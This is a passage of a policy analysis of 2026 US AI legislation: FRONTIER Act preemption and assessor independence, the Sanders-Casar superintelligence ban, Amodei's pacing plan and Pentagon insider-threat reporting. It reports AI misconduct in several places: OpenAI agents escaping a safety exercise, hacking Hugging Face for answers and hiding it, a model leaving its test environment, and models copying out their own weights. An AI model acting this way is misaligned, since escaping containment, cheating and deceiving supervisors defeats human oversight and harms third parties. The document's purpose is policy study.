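Some companies could also escape both federal and state rules. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model. For example, a state might want a developer to report every serious failure of a small AI model that sorts calls to an ambulance service. The FRONTIER Act would not require such reports, because the model is far too small, but it might prevent the state from asking for them. A court could read the clause more narrowly, because its heading mentions only frontier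 AI. The clause would be better if it were limited to models that the federal duties cover.

The lack of an end date makes these gaps worse. DLA Piper notes that the June draft's rules for developers borrow heavily from the laws of California and New York, and from the Illinois bill. If Congress had in 2024 barred states from regulating these subjects, it would have had much less to borrow. The July bill would prevent states from trying any better rules they might devise for the models of 2030.

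The sponsors can fairly answer that an end date has its own risks. Under the June draft, the federal duties would have expired with the preemption. The duty to hire an IVO would have started after one year and ended after three, so the system would have operated for two years at most. Few organisations would build a laboratory and hire specialists for a market that might end so soon, and a developer that disliked its assessor could have waited for the duty to expire.

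Congress could instead keep the federal duties permanently and let only the preemption expire. States would then regain their powers unless Congress renewed the preemption, so developers would have a reason to show that the federal rules were working. The companies would rightly call this a worse deal than the one they were offered, but they would still get several years of uniform rules, which Congress has not yet given them.

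### Can an assessor judge its own client?

An IVO depends for its income on the companies it assesses, and the July bill increases this dependence by reducing the number of clients. If six developers were large enough to need an IVO and three organisations had licences, each IVO would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. An accounting firm with a thousand clients risks much less by offending one of them.

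The Act contains some protections, including rules on conflicts of interest, extra assessments if the Under Secretary orders them, and the threat of losing a licence. IVOs would also have to disclose their funding.

These protections are weaker than they could be. The Act itself bans financial ties and payment by result for the yearly compliance audit, but it leaves officials to set the rules for IVOs, which do the more important work. Extending the audit restrictions to IVOs would be easy, but it would not remove the basic problem, because even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can influence an assessor that wants to keep its client.

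Congress could have the government choose the IVO, or require developers to pay into a common fund that pays all the assessors. Either would reduce competition, which supporters of IVOs see as the system's main advantage. That seems acceptable, because a developer shopping for an assessor may be looking for a lenient one. A less drastic rule would let a developer choose its first IVO but require the Under Secretary's approval to dismiss it.

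### Is the immunity too generous?

Supporters can reasonably answer the complaint that victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue an IVO, because the developer would remain liable under ordinary law and would have far more money. A hospital that lost $300 million when an AI agent shut down its computers would gain little from suing a 60-person testing organisation as well. The immunity also covers only losses from a catastrophic risk, so a developer could still sue an IVO that leaked its trade secrets.

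The answer is less convincing on lawsuits, which also give people a reason to be careful. An IVO that followed the Act, the regulations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, whatever else it knew. If official guidance listed ten tests and an IVO's own staff warned that an eleventh was urgently needed, the IVO could run only the ten and still be safe from lawsuits, as long as the Act's other duties did not require it to pass on the warning.

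The sponsors have made one small concession to victims. The June draft would have required victims to detail each element of their claim before demanding any internal documents from the IVO. The July bill drops that requirement but still delays access to the documents, so victims would often have to describe deliberate wrongdoing without having seen the evidence for it.

### Are the duties too heavy?

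The direct costs look small for the largest developers. A company needs an IVO only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If an IVO, an auditor and the company's own compliance staff cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.6 per cent of AI spending for a company at that threshold. The company would also save some work by no longer having to follow different state rules for the same reports.

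Critics who favour light regulation have a better argument against the emergency power, which would create uncertainty. House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the companies can regulate themselves, and a broad power for the Commerce Secretary to halt models conflicts with that view. Investors might worry about an order that stops a model for 45 days before a court can examine the evidence. That is a reason to tighten the definition of an emergency or let a court review an order sooner, but not a good reason to reject the reporting duties, which cannot keep any model off the market.

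The Act requires little of small companies beyond transparency reports and incident reports. A start-up could write most of a transparency report in a few days, since it mainly describes what a model is for and how people may use it. Legal advice on whether a retrained model counts as a frontier model would be a greater burden, but officials could reduce that cost by giving clear examples.

The opposite complaint, that the duties are too light, is harder to answer. The Act would give the government far more information than it now has, and information can change companies' behaviour when customers, courts and journalists use it. But officials would have few options between a critical report and an emergency order for making a company fix a known problem. The preemption clause makes this more serious, because a state could not impose its own system of audits and corrections.

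### Progress in Congress

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, to the Science Committee. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, which gave them a better starting position than Hawley had with his testing bill in the Senate.

After a July incident in which an AI model left its test environment, Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the bill and pushed for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's record of 9 September shows no action after the two committee referrals, so neither committee had held a markup by then. No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill.

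The FRONTIER Act was competing with dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on the separate Cruz-Klobuchar bill, whose draft would also override state AI laws.

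If this Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities in both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

A new version would probably need a similar bargain. Democrats could write stronger duties, but they would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature. Trump wants preemption, so they would have to decide how much of it to accept. Their own AI commission opposed the June draft, which suggests that they would offer less preemption than Obernolte and Trahan did.

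Delay will also change each side's bargaining position. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets. Once developers have hired the staff and written the documents these laws require, a single federal rule will save them less money, and the states will have working systems to lose.

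## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and other proposals to halt or delay training

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced development, and then require developers to get federal approval before they release advanced models. Sanders and Casar want the government to step in before training starts. The FRONTIER Act would let developers train any model unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban only the deployment of untested models.

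### What counts as superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

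Without the part about modification, a developer could train a superintelligent model, teach it to refuse difficult tasks, and argue that it was harmless. That part means the model would still count as superintelligent if a week of retraining would remove the refusals.

The first definition does not specify which humans to compare a system with. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies and has made similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation. Such a model already matches an average adult across a broad range of tasks, though it may not match the best specialist in each field. If a court chose the average adult as the comparison, models that companies have sold for some time would count as superintelligence.

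*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Associated Press report on the bill as unveiled, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Exceeding that ability is a higher bar than matching it, but the description leaves the same question open. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is tighter, because a system that only matches people at most tasks does not meet it.

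### The precursor traits and today's models

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" it. The bill lists six such traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including deploying it only within a company. The magazine argues that this would outlaw frontier developers' current models.

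The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason compares this with figures published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. The trait also covers a model that automates research, however little time that saves, so a model could have it even if a doubling is not judged to be a "great" acceleration.

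Other traits include getting round restrictions to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ability to deceive humans. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident that involved both. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they had done, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

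| Trait | What models can do now | Would it cover models on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Write most of the code at major AI companies | Almost certainly |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Break out of a test and into another company's systems | Very probably |
| Deceiving humans | Hide cheating from their supervisors | Almost certainly |
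| Giving "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Explain a good deal of the underlying science | Depends on how much help counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Rewrite the instructions and software tools they work with | Depends on whether "functions" means more than the weights |

The OpenAI agents were taking part in an exercise, so they may not have been running on a model that anyone could buy. This makes little difference, because the bill would ban possession as well as sale. In their September press release, the sponsors also made the wider claim that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

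Reason is right about the bill's wording, at least for the leading general-purpose models. The bill's defenders could argue that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence. On that reading, the deception clause might not cover some simple systems, such as a chatbot that tells a customer a white lie. But it would still cover a model that can do AI research, because that is the most direct route to superintelligence anyone has proposed.

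Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare a narrow system, such as one that only reads X-rays, but not a general-purpose model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' records, because the same model can also write training code. The sponsors' press release suggests that they want to cover today's models, since it cites those models' capabilities as a reason to act. If so, they should say plainly that companies would have to withdraw widely used products.

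The list of banned traits is also hard to reconcile with the bill's plan for a new department to review advanced models after the pause and approve the safe ones. If nearly every advanced model has a banned trait, the department could lawfully approve very few of them unless it could grant exceptions.

Congress could fix much of this with better drafting. It could limit the first trait to systems that can do most of a frontier developer's research without human direction. For the weapons trait, it could use the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model gives help that is not publicly available. It could also apply the list only to models trained after the law takes effect, but the most worrying models of 2026 would then stay on the market.

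### The pause and the new department

The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A new board would give it scientific and technical advice.

Once the department has finished its rules, a company would submit a plan to it before developing a new model, according to Roll Call. The company would then need final approval before releasing the model to the public. This is a licensing system, which none of the bills in earlier sections would create. The 2024 Romney bill came closest because it included a power to prohibit a release.

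According to the sponsors' summary, the end of the pause depends on the department's work, and no date is given. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days looks too short for a new office to write its main rules, and a new department would probably need much longer.

This gives whoever runs the department a great deal of power over the pause. An administration could publish minimal rules within weeks and declare the pause over, or prolong it by consulting for years. Congress could also prolong it by refusing to fund the department. A deadline for the rules, with minimum contents written into the statute, would limit both kinds of abuse.

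Sanders had already tried a less direct way to slow training. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Inspectors can see a building site much more easily than a training run. But companies could go on training in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would also delay data centres unrelated to frontier models.

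### Prison for reckless violations

Violators of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could go to prison for up to 20 years, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That is twice the maximum in the Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act. Reason objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

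For example, a head of research might read an internal forecast that the next model has a 30 per cent chance of being able to hack into computers, and start the training run anyway. She could be guilty if the model turns out to have that ability, even though she did not want it to.

A rule like this makes sense because developers often cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so a law that punished only intentional violations would rarely apply to anyone. But under the FRONTIER Act, a person would go to prison for defying an order that names a particular model, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill, she would have to judge whether a model that does not yet exist will have a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Twenty years is a very severe penalty for misjudging that, and it makes the vague definitions a more serious problem.

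### Should one country stop first?

Sanders bases his case largely on what AI companies have said about themselves. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", he told reporters, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

Some employees of the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill in a statement quoted by Cappelletti. Cerón Uribe thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that companies should not gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

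Other people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But he opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

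Marcus's distinction is useful. In September President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If the lead is that large, the country could pause for several months and stay ahead, so competition with China is a weak argument against a short pause. It is a much better argument against a permanent ban that binds only Americans, because any lead eventually runs out. The sponsors answer that the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic ban would not wait for those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

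### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" to keep this from continuing unabated "until we have better control on the situation".

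There is no text yet. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The definition would decide almost everything. Consider three ways of using AI in a company's research:

- An engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the training software.
- A model proposes 50 experiments, and researchers choose which ones to run.
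- A team of AI agents designs, trains and tests the next model, and nobody approves the steps in between.

A ban that covered engineers who use AI to write code would forbid the way AI companies now write most of their software. Banning only unsupervised agents would be easier to defend, but a company could avoid the ban by having an employee click "approve" every hour. It is hard to write a rule requiring human control that this kind of approval would not satisfy. One option is to require that people understand and can explain each major change to a new model's design or training.

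A skinny bill could still improve on the larger one by banning the unsupervised use of a model to build its successor, instead of banning models capable of AI research. Companies could then keep selling those models to hospitals and law firms. This rule would be hard to enforce because the work happens on a company's own computers. Officials would need inspectors inside the companies, or at least regular reports on internal use like those in the FRONTIER Act.

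### Amodei's plan for a delay

Amodei has moved towards stronger rules during 2026. In his June essay he wrote that the measures safety advocates had sought, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were not enough. That month Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of models that failed its tests. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted developers to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He added that progress "will still seem fast".

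In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. When a company finished a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

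If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to build a successor until 30 April under a 60-day wait, or 30 May under a 90-day wait. They could keep working with their older model while the evaluators looked for dangerous behaviour in the new one.

A 90-day wait would have a larger effect the faster the company was already moving. If it produced a new generation every six months, the wait would stretch that to nine months at most, or four generations in three years instead of six. If AI-assisted research had cut the cycle to two months, the wait could stretch it to five. Evaluators would also most need the extra time when self-improvement was fastest.

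The main weakness is the phrase "much stronger". A company could release ten upgrades, each 10 per cent better than the last on some measure, and end up with a model about 2.6 times as good without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period would solve this, if the evaluators could agree on a measure.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar's narrower ban | Amodei's plan |
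|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill | Idea for a bill | Principles for a bill |
| What it would stop | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and, for a time, other advanced development | AI building better AI | Training that the government judges too risky |
| When it would end | The pause ends when rules and reviews are in place; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | When people have better control | Each wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days |
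| Models already on sale | Would probably ban the leading ones | Depends on the definition | No general ban |

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, often to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and safety staff more easily than a new competitor can, and a rule that slows everyone down may protect whoever is ahead.

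People who want much stricter rules than Sacks does have a similar worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. Casar similarly objected to voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

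Amodei had already answered the general charge in September. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for well-considered regulation even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, and that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Outsiders cannot check the company's motives. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September proposal, so Anthropic's rivals do not seem to think it would hurt them. But all three companies could benefit from rules that kept out other competitors.

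If "much stronger" meant stronger than any model in the world, only the leader would have to wait while its rivals could catch up, so it would be an odd rule for a leader to write for its own benefit. If it meant stronger than the company's own last model, a small company catching up with a much stronger model would also have to wait, and Sacks's charge would have some merit. Congress could choose the first definition, exempt small developers from the most expensive duties, and let officials rather than companies choose the evaluators.

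### Prospects in Congress

Press reports on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act name no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar, and as of 19 November 2026 the bill appeared to have had no hearing or committee vote. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will expire with this Congress in early January 2027.

The new Democratic majorities will make a hearing on the bill more likely, but not its passage, because it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and, realistically, Trump's signature. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Leading Democrats have not united behind a ban either. Maria Cantwell's October framework gave the federal government a role in testing models, which falls far short of a ban.

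Casar's skinny bill has a better chance of passing. He told his interviewer that it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. That hope has some basis, because Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have already united in opposing data centres, according to Axios. A waiting period like Amodei's might be even easier to pass, since it would slow recursive self-improvement without banning it, but Sacks's reaction suggests that the White House would resist that too.

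## The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act: duties for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers

About two weeks after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) put forward a much more modest bill that would not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to tell the department how they guard their models, who can access them, and when something goes wrong. An insider threat is someone who misuses access that an employer gave them.

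Section 1513 of the FY2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to include incident reporting in its security standards for AI contractors, but sets no date for finishing them. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue regulations on reporting, and it sets the reporting deadlines itself.

### Which suppliers

The bill would cover companies that have AI deals with the Pentagon worth $100 million or more and meet some further conditions, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Few companies have deals that large. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

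The words "up to" could determine whether a supplier meets the threshold. If the Pentagon orders only $30 million of work under a contract worth up to $200 million, the supplier passes the threshold on the contract's maximum value but not on actual spending. The regulations would need to specify which figure counts and whether several smaller deals are added together.

Contract value is also a poor guide to how much a foreign government would want a model's weights. A start-up might supply a very capable model for a $5 million trial. Gillibrand's earlier and wider bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), had no dollar threshold. It covered any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Pentagon, and let the defence secretary decide which models count. That follows the risk more closely, although a secretary who wanted few reports could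 designate very few models.

### What they would have to disclose

Suppliers would have to give the Pentagon a wide range of information, including:

- their policies, practices and security measures for their models
- who has access to the model weights and to training
- suspected material incidents affecting the technology's security, integrity or availability
- any unauthorised access to the data or models, and any theft or sabotage of them
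- past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted on its own without prompting or behaved in other "concerning" ways

The last item fits a bill about insiders because an AI agent that writes and runs code inside a company can have much the same access as an engineer. Gillibrand's June bill made the connection explicit by treating a model's attempt to copy out its own weights the same way as a theft by a person.

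This information goes out of date quickly, because companies hire people, move them between teams and change their software. A supplier would therefore have to certify at least every 90 days that what it had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

### How the deadlines would apply to a theft

| What the supplier must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Certify that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
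| Report a national security incident, such as theft of weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Seven days after discovering that it is material |

Suppose a supplier certifies its information on 1 March. On 4 March an engineer copies the weights to a private server, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on 20 April. The supplier must report the theft by 9 a.m. on 23 April.

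On 27 April the supplier's investigators find that the engineer used a flaw in a software tool that hundreds of colleagues also use, and conclude that the flaw is material. The supplier must report the flaw by 4 May. By 30 May, when its next certification is due, it must also have corrected its account of who has access and how it protects the weights.

In this example, the Pentagon could learn of the theft 50 days after it happened without the supplier missing a deadline. The 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't make a company discover a theft sooner. The certification helps a little, because a careful supplier would check its access records before signing it.

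Reporting a theft is useful even though nobody can recall the stolen copy by then. A foreign government that has the weights can test the model privately until it finds inputs that make it fail, then use those inputs against American forces that rely on the same model. Once the Pentagon knows about the theft, it can limit what it uses the model for or replace it.

Gillibrand's June bill had the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and detailed how reports would be handled. The supplier would describe the incident as fully as it could, including how the thief got in, what was taken and how the loss might affect military operations, and would send updates later. The defence secretary would pass the report to officials including the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force. The Armed Services Committees would be notified within seven days.

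The seven-day deadline looks easier to extend than the 72-hour one. If it starts only when the company decides that a problem is material, a company that takes a month to decide has a month and a week in total. The October bill may be stricter than this, because the Office of Senator Gillibrand summarised the June bill in nearly the same words, and that bill's text started the seven days when the company found behaviour that official guidance had listed or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". Under that test, the company could not extend the deadline by taking longer to decide.

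The June bill was less clear about which deadline applied to a flaw like the one in the example. It gave suppliers 72 hours to report credible evidence of vulnerabilities related to theft of weights, but seven days to report a failure of access controls that could let someone extract a model. The flaw fits both descriptions, so a cautious supplier would report it within 72 hours.

### Guidance that suppliers could ignore

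Suppliers would have to submit the reports, but following the Pentagon's advice on preventing insider threats would be voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 amendment to the FY2027 defence bill, gives an idea of what such advice could cover. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered the amendment, which contained voluntary guidance but no reporting duty for suppliers.

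Under Jackson's amendment, the Pentagon would identify the jobs, models and systems that need extra protection, and recommend stricter measures where access is more sensitive. The guidance would cover vetting staff, controlling and auditing their access, and watching for unusual behaviour. The Pentagon would update the guidance after a year, using a risk assessment, and report to Congress by 1 July 2028. The amendment states that contractors would not have to adopt any of the measures.

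Combining guidance with compulsory reports is better than guidance alone. Suppose the Pentagon recommends that no employee be able to copy a full set of weights without a second person's approval, but a supplier lets 300 people copy them alone. The supplier has broken no rule, and under Jackson's version the Pentagon might never find out. If the supplier has to disclose its security practices, the Pentagon can raise the matter when the contract comes up for renewal.

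A supplier with poor security could comply with the October bill as long as it described that security honestly. Only binding standards, such as those the Pentagon must write under section 1513, would require the supplier to improve its security.

### If a supplier does not report

Gillibrand's June bill required a reporting clause in each contract. It set no fine, but a supplier that failed to report would have broken its contract, and the Pentagon could have used the usual remedies, such as ending the contract. Regulations under the October bill could work similarly.

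The certifications would add a more serious risk, because a supplier that knowingly signed a false one to keep getting paid could face triple damages under the False Claims Act. That should deter deliberate cover-ups, but it would do little to prevent deadlines being missed because staff were disorganised.

Ending a contract is a clumsy punishment for a late report, because if thousands of people at the Pentagon use a model every day, removing it could hurt the department more than the supplier. The department's threat to end a contract is more believable because it has several suppliers on its classified networks. A daily fine like the ones in the FRONTIER Act would still be easier to use, and Congress could set it low for a short delay and high for concealment.

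### Why Banks and Gillibrand want it

Banks is mainly worried about Chinese espionage. In April 2026 he and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. Their letter, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites the case of a former Google employee, a Chinese national, whom a jury had convicted earlier that year of stealing information about the company's AI. The senators argued that stealing a model's weights is more like taking the finished product than taking a blueprint.

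They asked each company how many people can access its model weights, how that number has changed, and whether it believes it can keep the weights from Chinese spies. They also asked whether it has a policy of reporting thefts to the government and, if not, why not. The best argument for making these reports compulsory is that a company has good reasons to keep a theft quiet, since the news could alarm its customers and investors.

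But the bill would not cover every company that Banks is worried about. Anthropic, Meta, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab received the letter, but none of them was part of the May agreements. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models. Unless these companies have other large Pentagon deals, the bill would not require them to tell anyone if a spy stole their model weights.

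Gillibrand emphasises the military's own use of AI. She told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards using very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and that this could have catastrophic consequences for national security. She had said almost the same when she introduced her June bill, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

Her reason fits the June bill better than the October one. In June she proposed limits on what the Pentagon could do. A senior official would have had to approve in writing any AI that supports decisions to kill or certain cyber operations. The bill would have banned the Pentagon from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and it would have restricted autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track people inside the United States. The reporting duty was one section of that bill. It could help the Pentagon decide whether to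 trust a model with a task, because officials would know if the model had deceived its developer, but it would not rule out any task.

The two senators' concerns overlap more than their public statements suggest. The April letter also asked what companies would do if a model itself tried to copy out its weights or acted against its operator's intentions in a way that threatened national security. In May, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published questions about how the government could get the insight it needs to assess models for loss of control and automated AI research, and which incidents companies should have to report. A reporting duty serves both senators because the same kind of report can cover spies and misbehaving models.

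### The cost to employees and suppliers

To report insider threats, a company has to monitor its staff. It might record which files each engineer opens and use software to flag unusual activity, such as a large download at 3 a.m. If a supplier monitors 2,000 people and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each month, about 20 innocent people come under suspicion every month. If the software also flags one real thief, about 20 of the 21 people flagged that month are innocent.

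The bill gives suppliers 72 hours to report suspected incidents, which is not long enough to clear everyone. A company that fears missing the deadline may report an employee to the Pentagon before investigating properly, which could ruin the career of someone who was only working late. The regulations could reduce this risk by letting suppliers describe a suspected incident without naming anyone until they have solid evidence. Gillibrand's June bill ordered the Pentagon to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities in the reports, but it did not mention employees' personal information.

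Monitoring can also discourage people from speaking up, because the records that would expose a spy would also identify an employee who took evidence of a safety problem to Congress or a journalist. Companies may already keep such records, but a law on insider threats makes it easier for them to justify collecting more.

Chinese employees have particular reason to worry. Banks and Grassley asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them can access the weights, and which jobs are closed to them. The senators cited a report that China's security ministry targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and can pressure those with relatives or money in China. The danger is real, and these employees are among its victims. But a company that expects the Pentagon to study its access list might stop giving them sensitive work, or stop hiring them. That would be unfair,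 and it would not stop a spy service from recruiting an American engineer with gambling debts. Strict controls on what any one person can copy would protect the weights regardless of the thief's nationality.

Suppliers could reasonably object to the paperwork as well. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a company whose model weights were stolen would have to report to both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department within 72 hours, under different definitions. Under the June bill, suppliers would mention any report they had made to another agency, but all their other reporting duties would remain. A single form that every agency accepted would be simpler and would give a company's security team more time to respond to the theft.

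A collection of reports on the weak points of the country's leading AI companies would also be a valuable target for spies. The Pentagon would have to guard it at least as carefully as the suppliers guard their model weights. The collection would be less useful to a spy looking for someone to bribe if the Pentagon asked only for the number of people in each role who have access, not their names.

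### The version in the defence bill

The annual defence bill included a similar proposal before Banks and Gillibrand put forward their separate bill. In early June, Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her wider bill as amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to Nextgov. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". This title nearly matches the October bill's description of its own purpose. In a television clip summarised in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described the reporting duty as bipartisan legislation he had worked on in the defence bill.

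The October bill therefore looks like a second way to pass a proposal that was already in the Senate committee's bill. This made sense because Senate Democrats had blocked the defence bill in July over the war in Iran. But the October bill had only three months to pass before this Congress ended, so the defence bill remained the more realistic way for the duty to become law.

No version of the Act was law as of 9 December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had released a defence text the day before, but the Senate had not accepted it, so the future of section 1634 was still unsettled. The easiest compromise with anyone who objects to the section would be to keep the voluntary guidance, as in Jackson's amendment, and drop the compulsory reports. The Pentagon would then not find out whether its suppliers had followed the guidance.

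## The FY2027 defence bill: AI testing, AI security and chip controls

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the most likely way for an AI security measure to become law before this Congress ends in early January. The text that House Republicans released on 8 December 2026 contains three sets of controls on AI chips and a small trial of security tools for AI systems. Earlier drafts also had measures to record the Pentagon's AI failures, speed up its approval of new models, and set rules for AI that influences the use of force. As of 9 December, the 8 December text was still awaiting a vote.

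### From committee to the December text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 8800, began its passage on 13 May. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, after a 14-hour session, according to MeriTalk. Only two members had voted no a year earlier. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027* still described the bill as a continuation of "strong bipartisan work".

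The Senate committee reported its own bill, S. 4784, on 15 June. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on it, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected to the bill's overall cost and to the war in Iran. The House passed its bill on 22 July, with six Democrats voting for it and seven Republicans voting against.

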